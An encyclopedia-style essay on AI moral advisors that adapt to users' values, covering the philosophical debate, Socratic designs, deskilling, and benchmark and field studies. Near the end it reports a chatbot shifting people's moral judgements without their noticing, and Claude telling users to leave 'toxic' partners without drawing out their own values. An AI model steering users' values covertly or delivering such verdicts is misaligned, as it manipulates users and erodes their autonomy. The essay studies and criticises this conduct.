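# The philosophical debate over artificial moral advisors that adapt to each user's values

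## What is an artificial moral advisor that works from the user's own values?

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that helps a person decide what they morally ought to do. Some designs would apply a single moral theory to every user, while others would start from the user's own values and work out what they imply in the case at hand. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed an advisor of the second kind in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, and much of the later debate starts from their proposal.

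One example is a person who cares about the environment and wants to recycle an empty cup. Her moral commitment is simple, but she may not know what the cup is made of or whether waste from the nearest bin goes to a plant that recycles anything, and she has a train to catch. So she often picks the wrong bin. Similarly, a shopper who wants genuinely free-range eggs ends up choosing by the picture on the box.

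Both people fall short of their own standards because they lack facts and time. In other cases, people apply their principles inconsistently. Outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which sicken and kill more people, did not. A sudden, unfamiliar disease frightens people more than a slow, familiar one, and their fear overrides their principles about when to restrict liberty. Giubilini and Savulescu also cite research on committed egalitarians whose particular judgements are still influenced by racist intuitions. They add that a person can reach the right judgement but fail to act on it through weakness of will, perhaps just because of low blood sugar. Advice helps much less with weakness of will than with the other problems.

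Moral enhancement is any deliberate attempt to improve people's moral judgement, motives or conduct. Education is the usual means, but philosophers had also been debating biomedical ones, such as raising serotonin to reduce aggression or giving the drug propranolol to reduce racial bias. Savulescu had already suggested using software. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) described a system that would monitor its user's body and surroundings, point out biases and advise on the right course of action according to the user's own values.

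### The forerunner: weights on a list of values

The mechanism of 2015 was quite specific. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes it at length. The user sees a list of values, among them not harming others, fairness, legality, environmental protection, keeping promises and maximising overall benefit, and gives each one a weight between 0 and 1. For every course of action open to the user, the system estimates how far the action would uphold or compromise each value, on a scale from 1 (fully upholds) to −1 (fully compromises). It then scales these estimates by the weights and recommends the best option. The natural way to read this is as a weighted sum,

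$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i(a)$$

where $w_i$ is the user's weight for value $i$ and $v_i(a)$ is the degree to which action $a$ upholds it.

In Savulescu and Maslen's illustration, a user gives a weight of 1 to not harming others, 0.5 to legality and 0 to the environment. If she discovered a colleague's minor offence, the system would score each option by multiplying its effects by these weights and adding the results. Reporting the offence fully upholds legality (1) but does the colleague considerable harm (−0.8), so it scores 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Keeping quiet compromises legality (−0.6) but spares the colleague (0.4), so it scores −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1, and the system recommends silence. If her weight for legality were 1, reporting would score 0.2 and silence −0.2, so the system would recommend reporting. Effects on the environment, however large, would not change either score because she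 gives them a weight of 0.

The user supplies only the weights in this calculation. Someone else, or a program, has to decide that reporting the colleague scores −0.8 on harm rather than −0.3, and that is at least partly a moral judgement. So even if the user sets every weight, the system contains some moral opinion that she did not supply.

Besides the arithmetic, the system has four components: a monitor of the environment, a prompter that alerts the user to morally important situations, the adviser itself, and an observer that tracks what the user does. The adviser might warn that sleep deprivation makes people more inclined to utilitarian decisions (those that aim at the greatest overall benefit), so the user's present view may not match her more lasting principles. Klincewicz reports that if the observer records the user repeatedly acting as though legality mattered more than fairness,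 the system changes its settings to match. But the system was built because people's conduct falls short of their values, so if it infers values from conduct, it will sometimes treat a lapse as one of the user's values.

### How the later design works

Giubilini and Savulescu keep the basic idea but are much less exact about the arithmetic. The user enters moral criteria, which can be values, goals or principles. Since most people do not think of themselves as utilitarians or Kantians, and many would not know the words, the advisor can also ask what the user thinks is appropriate in various circumstances, store the answers and work out a set of rules that fits them. Someone looking for a restaurant might get a list of possible concerns, such as animal welfare or fair trade, and the advisor would apply her choice to later searches. Giubilini and Savulescu think this also provides some moral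 education, because the list may include concerns that had not occurred to her.

For the facts, they turn to ambient intelligence, meaning software that uses sensors and databases to register its user's surroundings. An ordinary restaurant finder already does this on a small scale. It takes in information about the city, turns it into a map, picks out the places that meet the user's criteria and displays them. The same steps work when a criterion is moral, such as "serves meat only from non-intensive farms" instead of "cheap and close". An American app from the Humane Eating Project was already doing roughly this for vegan, vegetarian and humanely raised food.

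The user's values also determine which facts the advisor collects. For a strict utilitarian, it would estimate the expected utility of each option (the value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability) and base its advice on that alone. For a religious user, it would give expected utility some weight but also look for other information. The output can be a single recommendation or a list of options ranked by how well they fit the user's standards. Friends or partners could also share their values with the system, so that it reminds a man booking dinner that his partner is vegetarian.

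Users who would rather not specify anything could choose a version of the advisor that experts have already programmed. For example, someone who wants to be a good Catholic but doesn't know which principles apply to her problem could choose one programmed by Catholic moral experts, and a utilitarian could choose one programmed by utilitarian philosophers. The user's only contribution would then be choosing the version. Whether the advice still comes from the Catholic user's own values depends on how much a commitment to Catholicism already contains, and many Catholics would say it contains nearly everything. In all versions, experts would also install moral filters, which limit the values the advisor will accept.

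Giubilini and Savulescu proposed their advisor years before the public had chatbots built on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. The journal *Philosophy and Technology* accepted their paper in March 2016 and published it online in December 2017, though later writers usually date it to 2018. Their example of advanced software was IBM's Watson, which could interpret a patient's description of symptoms, check it against medical databases and suggest a diagnosis. The least developed part of their plan was questioning a user about her values, and this is the part that language models have done most to make practical. Giubilini and Savulescu have since proposed a design built on such models.

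### The comparison with Firth's ideal observer

The paper is philosophically ambitious because it uses the ideal observer, an idea that Roderick Firth set out in 1952 to explain what moral statements mean. For Firth, calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with disapproval. He gave this observer six traits. It knows every non-moral fact, and it is "omnipercipient", meaning that it can hold all those facts vividly in mind at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and in every other respect it is like an average human being. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe quotes Firth's remark that any plausible description of such an observer will be "a partial description of God". He objects that human beings have no clear way of knowing how such a remote judge would react, and no clear reason to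 care.

Firth's observer had to know all the facts, because a rule for selecting the morally relevant ones would have built a moral view into what was supposed to be a definition of morality. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor cannot know everything, so it has to select, and it takes its standard of relevance from the user. Relying on the user's standard gives them a better reason than limited hardware for giving up omniscience. It also means the advisor is not what Firth called absolute, because its statements depend on a particular person's outlook.

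The advisor is disinterested in that it gives no person or course of action special treatment unless the user instructs it to. An egoist could give that instruction, and Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the machine would then be working towards something that many definitions of morality exclude. The advisor is fully dispassionate because it only processes information, though it might still recommend compassion towards someone who is suffering or anger at an injustice. It is consistent in that the same criteria, relevant facts and kind of request produce the same advice. A machine is not a person, so Giubilini and Savulescu attribute the trait of being normal to an ordinary human being together with the tool she is using.

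Giubilini and Savulescu call the advisor a quasi-relativistic observer because it is relative to a user. When it outputs "you ought to do x", the full statement is a conditional: if these are your principles, you ought to do x. For example, if you want to reduce animal suffering, you ought to eat at that restaurant. A committed carnivore can agree with that sentence, and can also refute it by finding out that the restaurant buys from factory farms. Only the if-clause is relative to the user, and the rest can be corrected like any other claim. The advisor's filters also exclude some principles from the if-clause altogether. Giubilini and Savulescu think ethical relativism is indefensible, and they treat the user-relative advisor as a practical first step away from it.

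Giubilini and Savulescu present the advisor partly as an answer to an old complaint that no human could be the ideal observer Firth describes. But Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, points out that such theories explain what makes acts right, without prescribing a way of making decisions or requiring anyone to occupy the observer's position. If Kawall is correct, Firth's theory never needed a working model. The advisor would not be a working model anyway, because it determines which acts fit the principles it has been given, while the reactions of Firth's observer determine which acts are right. Firth's six traits are probably more useful as an engineering specification, a list of human weaknesses (ignorance, partiality, mood, inconsistency) that the machine should lack.

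### The utilitarian donor and reflective equilibrium

The advice will sometimes seem wrong to the person who asked for it. Giubilini and Savulescu expect this, since the advisor is meant to make up for unreliable intuitions, and they consider it a strength. Their example is a donor who wants to be altruistic in a utilitarian way, as effectively and impartially as possible. The advisor keeps recommending that he give most of his income to charity, but he intuitively sees giving that much as admirable but well beyond duty.

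Reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls proposed for moral and political philosophy, is the standard philosophical account of what to revise when a person's moral views conflict. The person starts with considered judgements, looks for principles that would explain them, and adjusts each to the other until they agree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, the narrow form matches principles to the person's initial judgements and allows only minor corrections. The wide form also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from philosophy and the sciences, and it leaves every initial judgement open to revision. Rawls endorsed the wide form, as did Norman Daniels, who developed the method further.

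The donor can look for what Giubilini and Savulescu call narrow equilibrium by staying within utilitarianism. He may convince himself that giving away a substantial part of his income is a duty after all, or he may soften the advice and give a third instead of half. He can also look for wide equilibrium, if he decides that he doesn't want to hold such a demanding theory and starts comparing it with religious or duty-based views. He could end up with a mixture of several outlooks, or with what Savulescu calls "easy rescue" utilitarianism, which requires people to do the most good only while the sacrifice stays modest. The advisor would store the new criteria and use them next time.

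Rawls wanted to admit only those judgements that people make when they are reasonably well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The donor's reluctance to give half fails the last condition, because the money is his. His move from a half to a third might be reflective equilibrium, or it might be self-interest, and an advisor that takes its criteria from him would struggle to tell which. Giving a third also doesn't produce coherence unless he revises his principle that he should give half.

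Wide equilibrium also requires comparing whole moral outlooks. A surprising recommendation can make the donor question whether he is really a utilitarian, but he then needs the arguments for the alternatives. Giubilini and Savulescu say the advisor could suggest other values, or report what admired moral figures chose in similar situations. In the basic design, though, the advisor applies the criteria it has and leaves the comparison of outlooks to the user.

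### What the advisor leaves to emotion

The donor's reluctance is also a feeling, and critics of Firth had long complained that his dispassionate observer left feeling out. The complaint applies at least as well to a machine. Psychologists have found that people make many moral judgements through quick emotional responses, and some philosophers hold that emotion is essential to moral judgement itself. Giubilini and Savulescu accept the psychological findings, but reply that emotions matter because of the functions they perform, and that a machine could perform some of those functions better.

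Proponents of such an advisor name two functions of emotions in moral judgment that it could take over. First, emotions stand in for reasoning that people lack the time or capacity to do, and the advisor would do that reasoning. Second, emotions draw attention to morally relevant features of a situation before people reflect on it. Disgust, for example, can alert someone to antisocial behaviour. But it is unreliable, because people who are easily disgusted are also more likely to condemn homosexuality, and their disgust need not reflect anything morally relevant about it. The advisor would instead point to whatever matters by the user's own standards.

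The reply is fairly persuasive on the first function, at least where the reasoning is the kind software can do. It seems weaker on the second. An advisor that uses the user's stated standards to flag what matters will miss whatever those standards omit, and feelings sometimes fill that gap. For example, someone with no opinion about the treatment of fish might form one after watching a crate of them suffocate on a quay.

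Giubilini and Savulescu concede that emotion has two further roles. First, if David Hume was right that believing something is wrong amounts to disapproving of it, a user needs a feeling to endorse the advisor's verdict, and they accept that the machine cannot replace that feeling. Second, emotion motivates people to act. Some patients with brain damage know how they ought to behave but do not do it, apparently because sympathy, shame and guilt no longer work in them as they should. Advice can do little about weakness of will, one of the failings that motivated the proposal, so the proposal can only be supplemented with other tools. An advisor with sensors might detect low blood glucose, which one study linked to aggression between spouses, and suggest putting off an argument. Neurofeedback, in which people learn to alter their brain activity by watching a readout of it, might strengthen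 empathy, though Giubilini and Savulescu describe that research as still in its infancy.

### The claim about autonomy

Giubilini and Savulescu defend the advisor partly by comparing it with drugs and genetic intervention. Critics they call bioconservatives object that biomedical enhancement threatens authenticity or human dignity, or fails to appreciate life as a gift. It is hard to see how these objections would apply to a program that people can consult or ignore, and Giubilini and Savulescu think the bioconservatives now have the burden of explaining how. The two authors do not claim that software is preferable to drugs, but they do think an external device is easier to assess. If a drug changes a person's dispositions, she must judge the change using her new dispositions, whereas the advisor's output is separate from her. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that this helps only up to a point,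 because she judges the advice by the same criteria she gave the advisor.

Their boldest claim is that the advisor would both respect and enhance the user's moral autonomy. It would respect her autonomy because it works from her own values and leaves her free to reject its advice, and enhance it by helping her put her moral outlook into practice. Savulescu and Maslen had made the same claim for the 2015 system, arguing that it would help people overcome their natural psychological limitations. Both versions assume that autonomy means living by one's own principles, and that ignorance, haste and bias are the obstacles. This seems right for the woman with the cup, who had already made her moral decision and only lacked a fact about plastic.

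It fits less well when moral questions remain after the facts are known. Klincewicz imagines John, a white American raised among racists, who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person. John sincerely gives justice and benevolence the maximum weight, so the 2015 system advises him to report the officer. He does nothing, because he doesn't think justice fully extends to Chinese people. Klincewicz concludes that a system tied to its user's values cannot achieve even modest moral enhancement. That conclusion is too sweeping, since the cup does end up in the right bin. But John's case weakens the claim about autonomy, because naming and weighting a value doesn't settle whom it covers or what it requires. Whoever settles those questions does much of the moral thinking. If autonomy includes doing that thinking oneself, an advisor that delivers verdicts could respect a person's autonomy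 without adding to it. For that reason, some philosophers have preferred a Socratic assistant, which questions the user's reasoning and leaves the verdict to her.

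## Does such an advisor improve moral judgement or weaken it?

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) argue that an advisor that gives its user verdicts does little to improve her judgement, even when the verdicts follow from her own values. They sort designs into three kinds (exhaustive, auxiliary and Socratic) by how much of the moral thinking each leaves to the user.

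### Exhaustive and auxiliary designs

In exhaustive enhancement, the machine makes the moral decisions and people carry them out. A brain implant could direct their behaviour, or a political system could punish anyone who disobeys the machine. Few people have wanted anything so drastic, though Eric Dietrich argued in 2001 that humanity should build morally superior robots and then let itself die out.

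Lara and Deckers object to a machine that settles every moral question. They argue that people disagree about which moral theory it should follow, and that its designers could make mistakes in programming whichever theory they chose. They also argue that the machine would end moral progress. One built in the nineteenth century might have preserved that century's views on slavery and the role of women. In their view, people who only obey the machine are no longer making moral decisions.

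Lara and Deckers also hold that no computer can be a moral agent. This objection has held up less well than their others, which don't depend on it. In their example, Geoff, who eats mussels, finds some unknown, mussel-like animals on a beach. If the animals spoke to him as he was about to boil them, he might be touched and change his mind, whereas a computer would keep applying the criteria its programmers had fixed. A current language model would easily recognise that the animals' speech matters morally, but that doesn't show it could be touched, and Lara and Deckers think moral judgement requires that kind of sensitivity.

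Lara and Deckers use the term "auxiliary enhancement" for designs in which the user supplies the values, the machine works out advice and the user decides. Savulescu's proposals with Maslen and with Giubilini are both examples. Lara and Deckers object that these designs still leave the user too passive. Once she has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject the advice, and she can do so without understanding how it follows from those values. If the machine broke down, her decisions might be no better than they were before she had it.

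Lara and Deckers also object that the machine never leads the user to question her values. She could change the settings at any time, but people seldom revise their moral values, and they expect this to happen even less when a seemingly reliable machine keeps turning those values into advice. The objection is a little unfair to Giubilini and Savulescu, since surprising advice can make the utilitarian donor in their example doubt his theory, but many users would probably never have such doubts. Savulescu and Maslen conceded that their system might encourage deference more than deeper reflection.

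### Moral deskilling

The complaint about passivity draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make moral judgements because they don't practise. As Landes, Voinea and Uszkai explain her view in *Rage against the authority machines* (2024), even a convinced utilitarian or Kantian has to notice what matters in a particular situation and interpret it to apply a moral rule. People learn to do this by doing it repeatedly, so if a device does it for them, they get less practice and become worse at it.

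Landes and colleagues compare this with satellite navigation, and cite a 2020 study that linked habitual GPS use to poorer spatial memory when people navigate without it. Losing the ability to read a map may not matter much, because map-reading is useful only for getting somewhere. Vallor thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, so people who could not act justly without a device would be diminished even if the device never failed.

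Lara and Deckers' complaint and Vallor's worry imply different outcomes. A user who learns nothing from her advisor will judge as well without it as she did before, whereas a deskilled user will judge worse. Evidence that advisors fail to teach would therefore not show that they do harm. The risk also depends on which task the advisor takes over. The woman with the recyclable cup loses practice at identifying plastics, which matters little to her character. Someone who lets a machine decide whether to report a colleague loses practice at weighing loyalty against legality, if she would otherwise have weighed them.

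### How the Socratic assistant works

Lara and Deckers base their Socratic assistant on Plato's picture of Socrates as a midwife who helps other people give birth to their own knowledge. Nobody enters a list of values beforehand. The user proposes an initial answer, the assistant examines her reasons, and she makes the final decision.

The assistant has six functions. It checks the factual claims behind the user's judgement, and it points out words that she uses loosely or that have several meanings, such as "person" or "death". It looks for errors in her logic, including conflicts between her judgements. It tells her about the main theoretical positions on her problem and warns her when she strays far from common sense or the law. It alerts her when sensors detect conditions that impair deliberation, such as lack of sleep, hunger, heat or noise. Once she has decided, it advises her on how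 to carry out the decision.

These functions suggest how the assistant would treat Giubilini and Savulescu's donor, whom Lara and Deckers don't discuss. Suppose he asks how much of his income to give. The assistant first asks for his own answer, and he says a third. When it asks why, he replies that he ought to do as much good as he can, but that half would be too much. The assistant asks whether "too much" means more than he can afford or more than morality requires. He says he can afford half, but that charities waste most of what they get. The assistant shows him the accounts of the charities he supports, and he drops that objection.

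He then says that everyone has a right to a life of his own. The assistant points out that he justified giving by the good it does, but justified stopping at a third by a right that holds no matter how much more good he could do. It asks which takes priority when they conflict. It might describe how utilitarians and their critics answer, mention that most people would consider a third extremely generous, and suggest that he sleep on it, since it is past midnight. It never recommends a figure, but if he settles on a quarter, it helps him set up the payments.

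Teachers had already used simpler programs of this sort. One presented the real case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted doctors to stop treating him. It showed students interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, periodically asked them whether the doctors should grant his request, and then offered material that might change their minds.

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?* (Lara, 2021) develops the design under the name SocrAI and compares it with a human teacher using the same method. Lara concludes that the machine is preferable if its designers take certain precautions, because it can process more information, never tires and lacks a teacher's emotional biases. He conceded that a human was much more agile in conversation, but language models have since removed most of that disadvantage.

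Lara also proposed that the assistant help users develop cognitive empathy, the ability to imagine what another person thinks and feels without necessarily wanting to help. Virtual reality would put the user in the other person's position. The 2019 paper had suggested that users would trust an assistant more if its language suited their personality and emotional state, but Lara now thinks assistants should not imitate the user's emotions or take a human or animal form, because attachment could make the user dependent or easy to manipulate.

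Better reasoning doesn't guarantee better conduct, and both papers acknowledge that the assistant directly affects only the user's thinking. Both express the hope that good arguments will also change her feelings, and that she will act more readily on a conclusion she has worked out herself. Lara admits that many people will not enjoy the questioning. He expects the assistant to suit only those who already believe, at least to some extent, that an examined life is worth the effort.

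### Can the assistant be neutral?

Lara says that the assistant is neutral about substantive values, such as whether welfare matters more than liberty, and is committed only to procedural ones, such as clear concepts, sound logic and accurate facts. He argues that these standards would rule out many moral positions but leave several incompatible ones for the user to choose from. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, and Benjamin Lang (2025) reply that the assistant's standards and its choice of questions are not neutral.

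The assistant's design gives this reply considerable support. When Lara and Deckers argue that computers cannot be moral agents, they point out that "it is good to be consistent" is a value judgement, which someone can reject without making a logical mistake. Yet their assistant presses users to be consistent, and in a sense that requires more than avoiding contradictions. It prompts them to bring all their judgements under one ultimate criterion, or to supply a further criterion that reconciles them. A utilitarian already has an ultimate criterion, but someone who believes in several basic duties, with no formula for ranking them, will seem to have failed the test, even though some philosophers hold that view after long reflection.

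The warning about common sense raises a similar problem. One of the assistant's sample questions is "Do you know that this is not a common value?" In a slave-owning society, an opponent of slavery would have faced this question constantly, and her neighbours never would. Lara and Deckers intend it only as a prompt to think harder, but it subjects majority views to less scrutiny, which is awkward given their concern for moral progress.

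Cognitive empathy seems neutral, since a torturer could have it too, but Lara's reason for including it is less neutral. He holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that considers everyone's beliefs and interests equally. An egoist rejects that standpoint, and so might someone who thinks she simply owes more to her family than to strangers.

The choice of questions matters as well. The assistant could begin by asking the donor what another thousand pounds would do for children at risk of malaria, or what he owes his own children. Both are fair questions, but they could easily lead him to different figures.

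The assistant is still less partisan than a machine that runs on Bentham's utilitarianism. Users can challenge a question more easily than a hidden weight, and Lara wants them to be able to pause the dialogue and ask where the assistant got its information. But it would be more accurate to say that the assistant has relatively few moral commitments, which its designers could disclose, than to call it neutral.

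### Authorities and sources of inspiration

Landes and colleagues rely less on neutrality when judging advisors. In their example, Rahij notices that it has started to rain. He can tell Sonja, who then learns it by deferring to him, or he can point at the window and inspire her to look for herself. Moral deference likewise means accepting a moral verdict because an advisor gave it, without grasping the reasons for it.

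Landes and colleagues draw three arguments against moral deference from other philosophers. Alison Hills argues that deferring doesn't give people understanding. Someone who has only heard that stealing from a friend is wrong will struggle with a slightly different case. Iskra Fileva argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral reasoning, and that those who defer leave the work to others and risk following a misguided authority. Robert Howell and Roger Crisp argue that virtue and practical wisdom need exercise, and Landes and colleagues compare deferring to skipping leg day at the gym.

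Inspiration also works when the source is unreliable. Rahij often jokes that Sonja has botched her statistics, and one day the joke makes her think back over her draft and notice a real mistake. Similarly, a user can learn from a language model that is wrong or has no beliefs, as long as she checks the matter using her own judgement.

By this standard, exhaustive designs rank lowest because they are the purest "authority machines". Auxiliary designs rank somewhat higher because the user participates more, but they still tell her what to do. The Socratic assistant ranks highest, together with iSAGE, the personalised language model that Giubilini and colleagues propose as an aid to self-knowledge.

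The distinction is useful, but it doesn't match the designs exactly. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that a question such as "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can convey a verdict, while a flat assertion can start someone thinking. Their case against auxiliary designs is strongest when the advisor gives no reasons, and language models readily produce reasons. Users might learn as much from an auxiliary advisor that explained its advice and invited disagreement as from a Socratic one. Conversely, a user could treat the Socratic assistant as an authority by guessing which answer its questions favour. Its designers would have to make it credible enough for users to take its questions seriously, but not so credible that they stop thinking for themselves.

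The ranking also depends on how Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement. They count something as enhancement only if it improves people's motives, so they too must assume that better understanding leads people to care more.

### What the studies measure

A Socratic assistant needs a model that can reason about morality, but Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) complain in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that Lara and Deckers never specify what patterns of reasoning it should follow. They propose that the model first turn an abstract value into a precept for the situation, then check whether the consequences of each action satisfy that precept. They call the first step abductive, because it works backwards from the value to a rule that would satisfy it. The second is deductive. In one of their scenarios, a doctor considers helping a terminally ill patient to die. The model derives from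 the value of sanctity a precept to uphold the sanctity of life, and concludes that helping would violate it.

Their benchmark, AMAeval, asks models to grade ready-made arguments of both types and to write their own. It combines the results as

$$\text{score}=0.5\,\overline{F1}+0.5\,\overline{Acc}-10\cdot\frac{MAE}{1.5}$$

where $\overline{F1}$ measures agreement with human graders on the ready-made arguments, $\overline{Acc}$ is the percentage of the model's own arguments that an automatic classifier accepts, and $MAE$ is the model's average distance from the human grades on abductive arguments. The best model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, had 52.2, 83.4 and 0.84 on these measures, which gives a score of about 62. The worst scored about 25. Models were generally weaker at abductive reasoning. Gemma 3-12B, for instance, produced acceptable deductive arguments 98% of the time and acceptable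 abductive ones 80% of the time.

These numbers are rough, since the classifier agreed with human graders on only about 75% of test cases. They also cover only open models from 2025 and exclude the reasoning models of the time, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. AMAeval does at least grade reasoning. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. But a model could get full marks on AMAeval and still leave its users unable to reason without it. Klincewicz's John, who valued justice but didn't extend it to Chinese people, went wrong in deriving a precept from a value. Users probably need to practise this step themselves more than any other.

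*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. They rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot tried to make their judgement stricter or more lenient for four of the acts and chatted about neutral topics for the other four. Forty-seven participants rated the acts once more 14 to 16 days later.

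When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating among these 47 fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though that comparison included only 26 participants. Ratings of the control acts barely moved. The immediate effects were mostly large, with a Cohen's d (the change measured in standard deviations) between about 0.7 and 1.6. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the change from the second rating to the third was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the effect lasted.

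Because the chatbot generally argued against the participant's initial leaning, some of the change in ratings could be the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the middle. The control acts would not reveal this drift because they mix high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this explanation.

The chatbot was meant to persuade, so the experiment doesn't test a Socratic assistant. It is still relevant to the dispute about neutrality, because the chatbot ended each reply with an open question. Asking questions evidently doesn't prevent a chatbot from steering its users. Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants were unaware of its influence. The ratings cannot show whether anyone's judgement improved or worsened, since people can change their minds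 for good or bad reasons.

Outside the laboratory, some people ask chatbots for the verdicts that Lara and Deckers want an artificial advisor to withhold. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, partly to find users who delegated moral judgement to it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, puts severe cases at roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate ones at 1 in 210 and mild ones at 1 in 70. In a moderate case, a user might regularly ask the chatbot whether she is a good person; in a severe one, she might say she trusts only its ethical guidance.

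In many of the severe cases, people asked about their relationships, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told them to leave, without helping them work out what they themselves valued. Users rarely pushed back. The overall rates understate how common this is when people seek personal advice, because about 40% of the conversations concerned software. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

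These figures measure potential, and Sharma and colleagues detected no case in this sample of a user actually adopting a value judgement at odds with her own values. But they could detect one only if the user gave some sign of it, such as regret, in the same conversation, so the result is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having adopted judgements that were not their own. A company that trains its chatbot on immediate approval may therefore end up with an authority machine.

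None of these studies measures the loss of moral skill. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to the user rather than by her capacities, so she could count as disempowered after delegating a judgement she is still able to make. Research on how AI affects thinking in general is also at an early stage. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers, of which only 21 concerned AI. Those 21 concentrate on abilities such as critical thinking and creativity, and they rely heavily on self-reports. Self-reports would be a poor way to detect moral deskilling, because someone who has stopped noticing the moral features of a situation is unlikely to be aware of the change.

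## Which of a person's changing values should the advisor follow?

An advisor could leave its user's moral skills intact and still give her advice that doesn't reflect what she really values. Suppose she enters her values at 25 and, at 40, asks about care for her dying mother. The advice may follow perfectly from her settings yet express commitments she has since dropped, or picked only because they looked good on a form. This is a worry about integrity, which means acting from commitments that are one's own and that hold together over time.

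### A dilemma belongs to someone

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral dilemma is always a problem for a particular person. In his main example, Adam's father Zack is in a coma. With aggressive treatment, Zack would probably live another ten years in reduced health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do, so he consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists. He follows the advice and sleeps well.

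Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who acts on a mechanic's diagnosis of his car. Anyone competent could do Brian's calculation for him, and if the mechanic is wrong, Charles can tell himself that he did the sensible thing. If Adam comes to regret his decision, he can't tell himself that, because he will regret what he did, however good the app was. Sparrow adds that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar choice about a parent can help Adam in a way that a machine cannot, because the machine has not lived a life that would give its advice weight.

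Adam's app isn't personalised, and the advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu propose needs less authority of its own, since it only works out what the user's principles imply. Sparrow also accepts that people facing dilemmas may seek advice, as long as they still treat the decision as their own. He claims that a person's character and history partly determine what her dilemma is, which Benjamin Lang treats as a reason to personalise advisors. Leuenberger argues in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025) that the personal nature of deliberation counts against personalised advisors and in favour of generalist ones.

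Leuenberger was responding to Queloz, who argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) that truths about how to live don't form a neat system. A language model therefore can't rely on working out some of these truths from others, and people have to decide more for themselves. Queloz argues in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025) that this limits both kinds of advisor.

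Sparrow's example raises another difficulty, which he doesn't pursue. Zack was a utilitarian philosopher who often put his own family first. If Adam wanted advice based on Zack's values, he would have to choose between the utilitarianism Zack argued for and the priority Zack often gave his family.

### Values that people form by choosing

*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) argues that most people have no stable set of values to enter into an advisor. The paper reviews research in moral psychology and reports no new experiment. Some of this research describes two systems that together guide a choice, one that attaches a learned value directly to an action and one that estimates the action's value from its likely outcomes. Each system's influence depends on the person's goals and experience, the time she has and the complexity of the task, so she may judge two cases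 with the same structure differently.

Framing also affects moral judgements. For instance, people judge a harmful act differently depending on whether it involves physical contact or whether the harm was inevitable. Over longer periods, people's values change in response to experience, other people's reactions and the media. But Liu and colleagues suggest that watching the video of George Floyd's murder could change someone's values quickly.

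They conclude that a user is never free enough of bias to enter her "true" values, because she partly constructs her values in response to the options in front of her. If she updates the settings by hand, she will do so only after noticing that her values have changed, and by then she may have acted on outdated advice. She may also misunderstand how she makes moral judgments. People tend to think praise and blame follow the same rule, but blame depends heavily on causation, control and the size of the harm, while praise depends more on motive. If a user asked her advisor to help her apply one rule to both, that rule wouldn't fit how she judges.

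Giubilini and Savulescu could reply that the advisor should correct this instability. Liu and colleagues respond that every way of representing a situation leaves something out, that no objective standard makes one representation the best, and that people need flexibility to deal with unfamiliar situations. But some of this variation does look like error. Someone who learns that her verdict depended on the wording of a question will usually want to correct it. An advisor with fixed inputs treats this shift the same way as a change in someone's views on racial justice after Floyd's murder, even though that person would probably resent advice based on her old settings.

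Liu and colleagues make a stronger, existentialist version of the objection using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he asks a priest for advice, he already has some idea of what the priest will tell him, so choosing the priest is part of making the decision. In Sartre's view, people create their principles by acting, so an advisor that needs those principles beforehand depends on a settled self that doesn't exist. That seems too strong, since the young man is torn only because he already cares about both his mother and the war. But he lacks a ranking of the two, and it is quite plausible that he will form one only by choosing.

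### iSAGE and knowledge of oneself

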